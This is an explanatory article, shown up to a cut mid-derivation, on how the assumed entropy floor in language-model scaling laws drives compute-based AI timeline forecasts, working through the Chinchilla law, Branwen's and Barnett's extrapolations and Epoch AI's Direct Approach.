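# How the assumed entropy floor changes AI timeline forecasts based on language-model loss

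## Cross-entropy loss, the entropy of text and the floor in a scaling law

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power (compute) for training. Some forecasts of advanced AI extend that curve. The forecaster picks a loss that would mark human-level ability, works out how much compute would reach it, and estimates when somebody could afford that much. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) described a method of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI developed into its Direct Approach.

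The loss curve levels off towards a constant called the floor. The floor is uncertain by tenths of a nat per token, while the target can be only a few hundredths of a nat above it. (A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model predicts at each step. A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the floor at 1.69 nats per token. A refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 1.82, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts it at 1.76. In a worked example in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024), the target is only 0.023 nats above the floor.

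### Loss as entropy plus divergence

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surprisal of the token that does come next is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is 0.69 nats if q is one half, 2.30 nats if q is one tenth, and zero if q is one. Cross-entropy loss, written L, is the average surprisal per token over a large body of real text.

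Suppose that after the words "the cat sat on the", real text continues with "mat" 70 per cent of the time, "floor" 20 per cent and "roof" 10 per cent. A model gives these words 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Its surprise is 0.69 nats at "mat", 1.20 at "floor" and 1.61 at "roof", and weighting each figure by how often the word really occurs gives a loss of 0.887 nats. A model that knew the true frequencies would still be surprised at times, and its loss would be 0.802 nats. This second number is the entropy of the source at that point in the text, and no predictor can average less. The remaining 0.085 nats is the cost of having the wrong probabilities. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In general, for true probabilities p and model probabilities q,

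L = entropy of p + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p·ln(p/q).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The floor on the loss is therefore the loss of the best possible predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the floor this way and derives a scaling law from the same identity.

For a whole language, the corresponding quantity is the entropy rate, H, which is the average uncertainty about the next token given all previous tokens, taken over an endlessly long text. The definition requires the statistics of the text to stay the same throughout and one long sample to be representative of the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu make these assumptions but concede that natural language does not really satisfy them.

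In the toy example, the loss was easy to split into entropy and divergence because the true frequencies were given, but nobody knows the true frequencies of English. A laboratory observes only the sum, L, and cannot tell from it alone how much is entropy and how much is the model's error. A measured loss is still an upper bound on H, and better predictors lower that bound. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models over long web pages and found that the average surprise per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. The upper bound therefore depends on the amount of preceding text as well as on the model.

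There is no comparable way to bound H from below. Liu gives the example of a string of digits from very far along in π. The string looks random to any ordinary predictor, but a short program generates it and its true entropy is zero. Text could in principle contain similar regularities that no model trained so far has learned.

### The Chinchilla law and its compute-optimal curve

Forecasters get their estimate of the floor from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

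L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that the same team then trained to test its conclusions.

The constant E is the irreducible loss, the value that L approaches as N and D both grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues say that it should correspond to the "entropy of natural text". The term A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the true probabilities. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the network sees a limited sample of text and takes a limited number of steps. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 nats and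 the data term is 0.163 nats. The predicted loss is 1.94 nats, and the floor E makes up nearly nine tenths of it.

A forecast needs loss as a function of compute alone. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so total compute is C = 6ND, and a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law gives

L − E = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

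The best model size is the one at which the derivative with respect to N is zero. That condition simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

which means that a one per cent increase in parameters and a one per cent increase in data would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

(Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its outer exponent, a slip that would change the result below by less than a tenth of a per cent.) When these go back into the law, the size term and the data term turn out to shrink at the same rate, and the whole expression collapses to

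L = E + M·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β) and M = 6^κ·(A·G^(−α) + B·G^β).

Along this curve, the two shortfalls keep the same ratio at every budget. With the published values, the model's finite size accounts for 45 per cent of the reducible loss, L − E, and finite data for 55 per cent. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) uses this constant ratio to recover A and B from a curve fitted to compute.

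The compute exponent κ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, and M is about 1,070 when C is in FLOP. Liu uses the same curve. Pearce and Song (2024) give the same formula for the exponent in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent is 0.178 instead.

Because the exponent is so small, getting closer to the floor takes much more compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/κ)), and cutting it to a tenth takes roughly three million times. The table shows the published curve over a range of compute budgets.

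| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, L − E (nats per token) | Total loss, L, with E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 10^28 | 0.054 | 1.74 |
| 10^30 | 0.027 | 1.72 |
| 10^32 | 0.013 | 1.70 |

Between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, the total loss L falls by only 0.08 nats, which would look almost flat on an ordinary graph, while the reducible loss L − E falls by a factor of four. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which used the terms reducible and irreducible loss, argued that such flattening need not mean diminishing returns. Its evidence came from image-generating models retrained to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly reached its floor. If text behaves the same way, the last few hundredths of a nat may matter a good deal,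 and a forecaster has reason to track L − E instead of L.

An error in the floor, E, causes an equally large error in the reducible loss, L − E, which is a much smaller number. At 10^28 FLOP, an error of 0.05 nats is 3 per cent of the floor and about as large as the entire reducible loss.

An earlier scaling law, published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had no floor to subtract. It made total loss a pure power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.057. Taken literally, this means loss would approach zero as compute grows, as if English were perfectly predictable. Pearce and Song, who compare this law with Chinchilla's, recommend including a constant for the floor.

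### The fitted floor, the entropy rate and human loss

People discussing loss targets often use "the entropy of text" to mean any of three numbers, and confusing them can make a forecast wrong.

The constant E comes from fitting a curve to training runs and extrapolating to infinite model size. Its value depends on the formula, on the architecture and data used in the runs, and on how far the runs extend. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that fits which match the same training runs almost equally well can diverge widely at larger scales. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) goes further and argues that a fitted irreducible error does not measure the actual irreducible error, because it reflects the shape of the curve within a limited range.

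The entropy rate H, by contrast, is a property of the text source and does not depend on any model. To equate E with H, Henighan and colleagues had to assume that an infinitely large transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with unlimited data could reproduce the source exactly. They also wrote that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. Every predictor's true average loss must be at least H, but a poor fit can put E above or below H.

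The loss of a person predicting text equals H plus the divergence between the text and that person's expectations. It must therefore also lie above H, and the evidence suggests that it lies far above. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in random passages from the web. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

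Loss is harder to measure in people than accuracy, because a person cannot write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the ratios of these likelihoods, over many comparisons, to estimate the probability that people implicitly give the real token. The resulting human loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because participants could choose among only eleven probability levels, some found the scoring confusing, and the method makes a badly calibrated person look like a bad predictor. In the other direction, the sampling method tends to understate the loss of any predictor unlike the model that supplies the alternatives. The gap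 was large enough that the ranking probably holds despite these problems, but the human figure is too uncertain to use as a precise threshold.

People write far better prose than GPT-2, even though they are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires finding one reasonable continuation, whereas a low loss requires assigning the right probability to every possible one, including details of names, spelling and formatting that no reader would care about. "Human-level loss" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean predicting text as well as a person does, which small models surpassed years ago. It could also mean producing text that a judge cannot tell from human writing. That requires the model's probabilities to match the source closely, which puts the target just above H.

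Writers have long confused the two. Liu's table of entropy estimates includes the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon obtained it by having people guess successive letters of a book. Writers have quoted the result ever since as a property of English, although the experiment measured human guessing. The upper figure is a valid upper bound on H, but the lower figure is not a secure bound because, as Liu points out, its derivation assumes an optimal guesser.

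### Converting between bits per character and nats per token

Shannon's figures are in bits per character and scaling laws are in nats per token, so comparing them takes two conversions. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats, and a token covers several characters:

nats per token = bits per character × characters per token × 0.693.

Liu ran GPT-2's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) over a collection of Wikipedia articles and found an average of 4.5 characters per token. At that rate, 1 bit per character is about 3.1 nats per token. Two estimates of the entropy of English that differ by 0.1 bit per character therefore differ by about 0.3 nats per token, which is nearly three times the reducible loss that the published law predicts at 10^26 FLOP.

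Converting in the other direction, at Liu's 4.5 characters per token, the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token becomes 0.54 bits per character. Liu sees most other estimates cluster well above that, at around 0.8. The conversion may explain part of the discrepancy. The 4.5 comes from GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the Chinchilla models used a different tokenizer with 32,000. If theirs averaged 4.0 characters per token, the same floor would be 0.61 bits per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token and calls it consistent with Shannon's 1 bit per character, assuming 3 to 4 characters per token. That range gives 1.23 to 0.92 bits per character, and Liu's 4.5 would give 0.82.

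Converting E, the target and the reducible loss to different units multiplies them all by the same factor and leaves κ unchanged, so the forecast compute requirement stays the same. But taking the floor from one tokenizer and the target from another can introduce an error, because loss per token depends on token length. For example, suppose two models predict equally well, at 0.8 bits per character. If the first averages 4.5 characters per token and the second 4.0, their losses are 2.50 and 2.22 nats per token. The second model looks better by 0.28 nats only because its tokens are shorter.

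Reporting loss per character or per byte removes this effect, but differences between datasets remain. Scheibner and colleagues found that a single tokenizer averaged 4.79 characters per token on web pages and 3.93 on poetry, so the conversion factor varies with the text. The poetry was also harder to predict per character, and no conversion can correct for that, because a different source has a different H. The Chinchilla floor applies to a particular mixture of mostly web pages and books, with about 4 per cent computer code. Barnett and Besiroglu warn that the fitted law applies only to the model and dataset used to fit it. Shannon's 1951 estimate used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the lower-case letters and the space. Its "character" is therefore a different unit from a character of web text, which can also be a capital, a digit or a punctuation mark.

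## Forecasts that wait for a fixed loss value

Two forecasts, from 2020 and 2021, took a fixed loss as human level and extended a curve until it reached that loss. Both came before the Chinchilla law supplied a floor for language models. Neither curve had a floor, so each could reach any target loss, including one that no predictor can attain.

### Branwen's extrapolation from GPT-3

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argued that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger, and used OpenAI's then-new model GPT-3 as the main evidence. Branwen made the forecast in a footnote, proposing to "irresponsibly extrapolate" GPT-3's loss curve to human level.

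The curve comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its team plotted the losses of fourteen models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters and the largest with 175 billion, and found that they followed a power law in compute with at most a slight departure at the top. Branwen used it in the form

L = 2.57·C^(−0.048),

where C is in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives it a loss of 1.73 nats per token.

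To set the target, Branwen looked for benchmarks on which both people and GPT-3 had a score, and found very few. The most useful was LAMBADA, a test of guessing a missing word from a long passage. Its scores are perplexities, the exponential of the loss, so a score of 3 means as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely words. GPT-3 scored 3.0, or 1.92 after seeing a few examples, and OpenAI had estimated that people would score between 1 and 2. Branwen's best guess was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human. Half of GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is roughly 0.86, which the curve reaches at 8 × 10^9 petaflop/s-days. That is 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

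Branwen gave two dates for reaching the target. The first was 2027, if the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, though Branwen thought a result like this was a good reason to expect the trend to break. The second was based on cost. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, so 2.2 million times as much compute would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. OpenAI had estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, which would bring the cost down to $1 billion in 2038.

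The factor of two is the weak point. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that OpenAI cited no source for its human score on LAMBADA and probably made an educated guess based on how the test was built. Also, if the factor of two is a ratio of perplexities, as the LAMBADA scores suggest, the loss should not be halved, because halving the perplexity lowers the loss by a fixed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The target would then be about 1.04 instead of 0.86, and the same curve would require about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly one-fiftieth of what halving the loss requires.

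### The 0.7 figure and its units

Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen gives another estimate of human performance, saying that people predicting text can get "closer to 0.7 bits per character". The compute forecast does not use this number, which is a much higher loss than 0.86 nats per token once both are in the same unit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 4.3 characters per token in OpenAI's collection of web text. At that rate, 0.7 bits per character is 2.09 nats per token, and 0.86 nats per token is 0.29 bits per character.

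The essay does not derive the 0.7. It quotes Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3, and Branwen's own compilation of entropy estimates supports a value around 0.8. When a reader asked where the number came from, Branwen described it as a judgement based on the low end of Shannon's range, a theoretical estimate of 0.8 and various upper bounds of 1.3 and more. Branwen then rounded down because such studies tend to understate human ability, for example by using narrow genres and giving people little practice. That criticism is fair, but most of the inputs are estimates of the entropy of English, not measurements of people. In the one direct comparison, by Shlegeris and colleagues, people predicted web text worse than GPT-2 small, which suggests rounding up.

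Another estimate of human performance used at the time, a perplexity of 12 per word, rests on weaker evidence. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, who had people rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) and divided the number of top ratings by the number of bottom ratings. Shen's team fitted a cubic curve to the scores of the language models then available and extended it far beyond the best of them to estimate the perplexity of human writing. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro then compared this 12 with GPT-3's 20.5, which came from a different dataset.

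Forecasters also compared the 0.7 with losses in other units. When the Chinchilla law appeared in 2022 with a floor of 1.69, one forecaster asked how that could be consistent with an ideal performance of 0.7. Branwen replied that the 1.69 was in nats per token and the 0.7 in bits per character. Branwen's essay contains a similar mistake, the claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, since it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter.

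Converted to the same units, GPT-3's loss is already below 0.7. Its 1.73 nats per token is 0.58 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher, lists a measured 0.624 bits per byte for GPT-3 on a collection of web pages (in English text a byte is nearly always one character). GPT-3 had therefore already met a forecaster's threshold of 0.7 on web text, but not on other kinds of text, where the same table lists 0.80 for books, 0.95 for chat logs and 1.37 for mathematics exercises.

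Newer estimates near 0.7 bits per character do not support treating that figure as the human level. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds 0.77 bits per character for English prose from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long texts written by GPT-5. The method reduces the text to 27 symbols and infers a simple statistical source from the substrings that recur. It estimates how unpredictable the text is without testing how well people predict it.

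### Barnett's trend lines

Matthew Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models*, extrapolated loss over time rather than over compute. Barnett collected record results on eight benchmarks from Papers With Code, drew a straight line through each set, and noted when the line would cross 0.6 bits per character, the lower end of Shannon's range for the entropy of English. Barnett defined "human-level" as a loss equal to the entropy of the text, and conceded that a model with such a loss would strictly speaking be superhuman, but thought the trends were heading there anyway.

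One fit of each line used a single point for each new record, and the other used a point every 14 days showing the record at that time.

| Benchmark | Crossing date, one point per record | Crossing date, one point per 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
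| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first method gives a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024. The second gives a median at the end of 2024 and a mean of January 2026. Barnett concluded that human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two unless the trends broke, with the mid-2020s as the central estimate.

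The two Penn Treebank rows show how imprecise the method is. Both use the same newspaper text, yet the line for models that predict words crosses 0.6 a decade before the line for models that predict characters. Barnett had not estimated the entropy of each dataset and listed this as a weakness of the analysis, along with patchy user-submitted data, a straight line chosen without testing alternatives, and recent records set by models with extra training data.

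Barnett's trend line was about right if models trained on extra data count, and badly wrong if they don't. He took an average English word to be 5.1 characters long, so 0.6 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.3 per word. Chinchilla, which was trained on extra data, scored 7.16 on WikiText-103 in March 2022, between the two dates in the table. (This assumes that its perplexity is per word, as is usual on that benchmark.) A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021), excluded models trained on extra data, and the best of the rest had reached only 14.8 by February 2023. Although Chinchilla crossed the line, it could not automate most work that can be put into words, as Barnett expected a human-level language model to do.

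For Penn Treebank, the equivalent threshold is a perplexity of about 10 per word, half of GPT-3's 20.5. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked people to predict the record at the end of 2024. The 18 participants settled on 19.9, barely better than GPT-3. The site annulled the question in January 2025, so it provided no test of the threshold.

### How the compute requirement depends on the floor

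With a floor in the curve, a fixed loss target behaves very differently. Take the compute-optimal form of the Chinchilla law, L = E + M·C^(−κ), and call the target L*. Setting L equal to L* and solving for compute gives

C = (M / (L* − E))^(1/κ).

The floor enters only through the gap L* − E. Taking logarithms,

log10 C = (1/κ)·[log10 M − log10(L* − E)],

and differentiating with respect to E while M, κ and L* stay fixed gives the sensitivity:

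d(log10 C)/dE = 1 / (2.303·κ·(L* − E)).

The 2.303 is ln 10. The result is how many orders of magnitude the requirement rises per nat of increase in the floor. With κ = 0.154, it is 2.82 divided by the gap. The table applies both formulas with M = 1,070 and a target of 1.90 nats per token, slightly below the 1.94 that the published law predicts for Chinchilla.

| Assumed floor, E | Gap, L* − E | Compute required (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude added per 0.01 nat of floor |
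|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 0.31 | 9 × 10^22 | 0.09 |
| 1.69 | 0.21 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.13 |
| 1.79 | 0.11 | 8 × 10^25 | 0.26 |
| 1.85 | 0.05 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.56 |
| 1.90 or more | none | no finite amount | – |

From the first row to the fourth, the floor rises by 0.26 nats, about 16 per cent, and the compute requirement rises by a factor of more than 100,000. With a floor of 1.89 nats, the requirement would be about 5 × 10^32 FLOP.

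The compute needed to reach a fixed loss grows without limit as the assumed floor approaches that loss, because each halving of the gap between the model's loss and the floor multiplies compute by about 90. A target 0.1 nats above the floor needs one more halving than a target 0.2 nats above it, a target 0.05 nats above needs two more, and a target at the floor needs infinitely many. Raising the assumed floor in equal steps removes a larger share of the remaining gap between the target and the floor each time.

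Raising the assumed floor therefore changes the requirement more than lowering it by the same amount. Starting from 1.69, a floor 0.10 nats higher multiplies the requirement by 67, while one 0.10 nats lower divides it by only 12.5. A forecaster who thinks both equally likely should expect that the true requirement might exceed the central estimate by more than it might fall short. If there is any chance that the floor is at or above the target, the average requirement is infinite, though the forecaster can still report a median.

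An error in the target shifts the forecast as much as an equal error in the floor, but in the opposite direction, because only the difference between the two matters. Estimates of human-level loss disagree on whether it is 0.7 or 0.8 bits per character. That difference is about 0.3 nats per token, which is larger than the whole gap in the second row.

The floor varies across the table while M and κ stay fixed. This shifts the curve up or down, so it no longer fits the training runs it was based on. Refitting the curve for each floor gives different numbers from those in the table.

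### What a curve without a floor assumes

Leaving out the floor is the same as setting E to zero. The compute needed to reach a target loss L* is then (M/L*)^(1/κ), which is finite for every target above zero. On Branwen's curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 10.5 per cent, no matter how low the loss already is.

Kaplan and colleagues, whose power laws were the model for the GPT-3 curve, saw no sign of levelling off in their data but wrote that it had to come, because natural language has non-zero entropy. They also guessed where it would happen. According to their fits, the training data for a compute-efficient model should grow only slowly, as about the 0.26 power of compute, and a model with so little data could not keep improving as fast as their compute law predicted. The two predictions start to conflict at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token.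 Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of its entropy. They warned that the numbers were highly uncertain, by as much as a factor of ten either way. The close match with Chinchilla's later 1.69 is partly luck, since the data and the tokenizer were different.

Branwen's target of 0.86 is half of that estimate. If the floor is anywhere near 1.7, no increase in compute would reach the target, whether 2.2 million-fold or larger. Branwen wrote that the curve might bend, "crossing over" to harder diminishing returns after perhaps a thousandfold increase, but the footnote extends the curve by a factor of two million without a bend.

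No fitted floor for language was available to use instead. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues subtracted a floor from the loss in their other domains, but for language they plotted only the total loss. The floor was also hard to see in the data, because over a limited range a curve that levels off at 1.69 can look like one that goes to zero. On a log-log plot, the slope of the total loss at any point is κ·(L − E)/L, where L is the total loss, E is the floor and κ is the scaling exponent of L − E. With the published Chinchilla constants, this slope is 0.053 at 10^20 FLOP, very close to the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues had found without a floor, but it drops to 0.017 by 10^24 FLOP. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model for the related reason that the slope differs between experimental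 regimes.

Barnett's straight-line forecasts go further and assume no floor at all, because a straight line reaches zero on a definite date and then goes negative. Barnett tested other thresholds, from 0.4 to 0.8 bits per character, and found that they changed the final date by a few years at most. But on a straight line every reduction of a tenth of a bit takes the same amount of time, so the test could not have revealed how steeply that time rises near a floor. If the true entropy of a benchmark is 0.7 bits per character, a predictor that hasn't already seen the text will never average 0.6 on it, and the forecast date for reaching 0.6 is meaningless.

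Barnett abandoned the method in 2023 after analyzing it with the Chinchilla law. The 2021 forecast had in effect set L* equal to E, and under that law, reaching E takes infinite compute. Barnett concluded that human-level loss must be slightly above E. The replacement method, which became Epoch's Direct Approach, was designed to calculate the distance between them.

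## How Epoch's Direct Approach turns a gap above the floor into compute

Barnett and Besiroglu calculate the gap between the target loss and the entropy floor from how much text a model should be able to write before a reader can tell that a model wrote it. A longer text requires a smaller gap, and they use the Chinchilla scaling law to convert the gap into training compute.

### Indistinguishable output as a test of competence

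The method starts from the premise that if a judge cannot tell a model's work on a task from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent at that task as the expert. Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. A lapse in competence would leave a trace in the output that a good enough judge could use to identify the model.

Barnett and Besiroglu measure this with the model's k-performance, the average number of samples of its output a judge needs to tell reliably that it isn't a human expert's. In their example, a grandmaster can identify a chess program only after 250 moves. Most chess games end well before that, so a grandmaster could seldom identify the program from a single game, and it presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

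For language models the samples are tokens, and the forecaster has to decide how many (k) a model must produce undetected. Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as the task because its researchers think a model that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative (able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did). They based k on the length of a paper.

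A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make, so a model can be competent and still easy to tell apart from a person. Imitating people is therefore sufficient for competence but may take more compute than necessary, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound.

Even in that direction, the premise is less secure for science than for chess. A list of moves records a chess game completely, but a scientific paper only reports on experiments done elsewhere. A model that invented plausible results could deceive a judge who saw only the text. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use tools and take unlimited time, which would help, but their calculation uses only the statistics of the text.

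### How an ideal judge decides

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a judge reads text from a person or from a model, so the odds start even. The judge is ideal and knows the probability of every token under both the human distribution p and the model's distribution q. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that the author is human by p/q for that token, which adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds. The judge stops when the odds reach a preset level in either direction. For 90 per cent confidence, that level is 9 to 1, so the log-odds must reach +2.20 (ln 9) or −2.20. Statisticians call this procedure a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald published its theory in 1945.

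The earlier example of "the cat sat on the" shows how the log-odds move. Seeing "mat", to which people give 70 per cent and the model 50, raises the log-odds for a human author by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. Seeing "floor" (20 per cent against 30) lowers them by 0.41, and "roof" (10 against 20) lowers them by 0.69. If the author really is human, the average change is

0.7 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.085 nats per token.

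This is the KL divergence calculated earlier, and the two match in general. On human text, the ideal judge's log-odds that a human wrote it rise by an average of KL(p‖q) per token, so a model's excess loss is also the average rate at which the judge gains evidence that the text is human rather than the model's.

A result called Wald's identity then gives the expected length of the test: the average log-odds at the moment of stopping equal the average number of tokens multiplied by the average change per token. At 90 per cent confidence, the judge stops at +2.20 on nine human texts out of ten and wrongly stops at −2.20 on the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76, so

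average number of tokens = 1.76 / KL(p‖q).

If every token offered the same choice as in the example, the judge would need about 21 of them.

Tokens in real text depend on one another, so the judge has to compare the probabilities of whole passages. To handle this, Barnett and Besiroglu again assume that language is stationary and ergodic. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, log-probability per token then approaches a constant as the text gets longer, and the average change in the log-odds per token is L − H, the model's loss minus the entropy rate. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found this a reasonable approximation but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries, the texts that matter most here.

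The approach also makes two less obvious approximations. First, the formula assumes that the judge stops close to the threshold. Sempere objects that a model might be almost perfect apart from rare, glaring mistakes, like the badly drawn hands in some AI-generated pictures, and one such mistake would carry the judge far past the threshold. Second, training loss measures KL(p‖q), the divergence on human text, but the relevant quantity is KL(q‖p) when the model is the author. In the example, these are 0.085 and 0.092. Liu treats them as equal once the model is close to human.

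An extreme case suggests how much these approximations matter. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that one token in a hundred is something no person would write. Its excess loss is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and the formula predicts a test of 175 tokens. If the author is the model, KL(q‖p) is infinite, but the test still lasts about 90 tokens on average. It ends early because the first impossible token ends it. If the author is human, the test lasts 219 tokens. The formula is wrong by at most a factor of two in this case, far less than the uncertainty about human judges.

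### The slowdown factor

Human judges do not know the exact probability of every token, so they need more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent the difference by a single number, the slowdown factor s. In one version of the idea, people weigh every token but change their log-odds by only 1/s of the correct amount. In the other, they notice only a random 1/s of the evidence and weigh that part correctly. The average change per token is the same either way, and Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that a human judge needs s times as many tokens. If the judge is to need k tokens, the gap between the model's loss and the floor must be

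L − E = s·c/k,

where c is 1.76 according to the formula above.

The two versions imply slightly different values of c. Judges who miss most of the evidence still stop on the wrong side one time in ten, so c stays at 1.76. Judges who underweigh all the evidence do not stop until the correct log-odds are s times 2.20, when they are almost never wrong, so c rises to 2.20. The choice of version changes the final compute requirement by a factor of about four.

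The underweighing version is hard to believe for large s. If s were 53, judges would say they were 90 per cent sure when the correct odds were 9^53 to 1. They would soon notice that they were always right and start deciding earlier. Sempere similarly objects that people could estimate their own slowdown and correct for it. He also suspects that human judges sometimes mistake evidence for one side for evidence for the other. Such judges might decide quickly and often be wrong, which a single slowdown factor cannot represent.

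Epoch AI had no reliable data on s, so it polled its own staff. The poll produced a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI calls s perhaps the most subjective of the model's parameters.

Liu made a rough estimate of s from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, after 30 to 50 tokens by Liu's estimate. Liu converted this accuracy to log-odds and divided by the number of tokens, which gave 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. Under the Chinchilla law, GPT-4, one of the models in the game, has a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token. Dividing that loss by 0.01 to 0.03 gives an s between 5 and 14.

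That range could be too low or too high. The game also included other models, and developers tune chatbots to be useful rather than to reproduce the statistics of human writing. The true divergence was therefore probably greater than 0.14, which would make s higher. But the players were casual, and the trained judges Barnett and Besiroglu have in mind should be faster, which would make s lower.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring s with an experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Comparing the average number of words they needed with the ideal judge's average would give s, and repeating the test with different models would show whether s is constant. However, the ideal judge's average depends on L − H, so an experimenter who used real human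 text would need an estimate of the floor to measure s. Liu adds that a phrase that never appears in the corpus has no measurable probability under the human distribution, and suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since the experimenter can compute every probability for both.

### The compute needed for one paper

Epoch AI takes a typical scientific paper to be 5,600 tokens long, based on an average of 8.4 pages, 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token. (Epoch's footnote gives the last figure as tokens per word, which would make the total 3,150.) With the median slowdown of 53.1, the target gap s·c/k is about 0.02 nats per token (0.0167 if c is 1.76 and 0.0208 if c is 2.20).

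Using s·c/k as the gap in the earlier formula for compute gives

C = (M·k / (s·c))^(1/κ).

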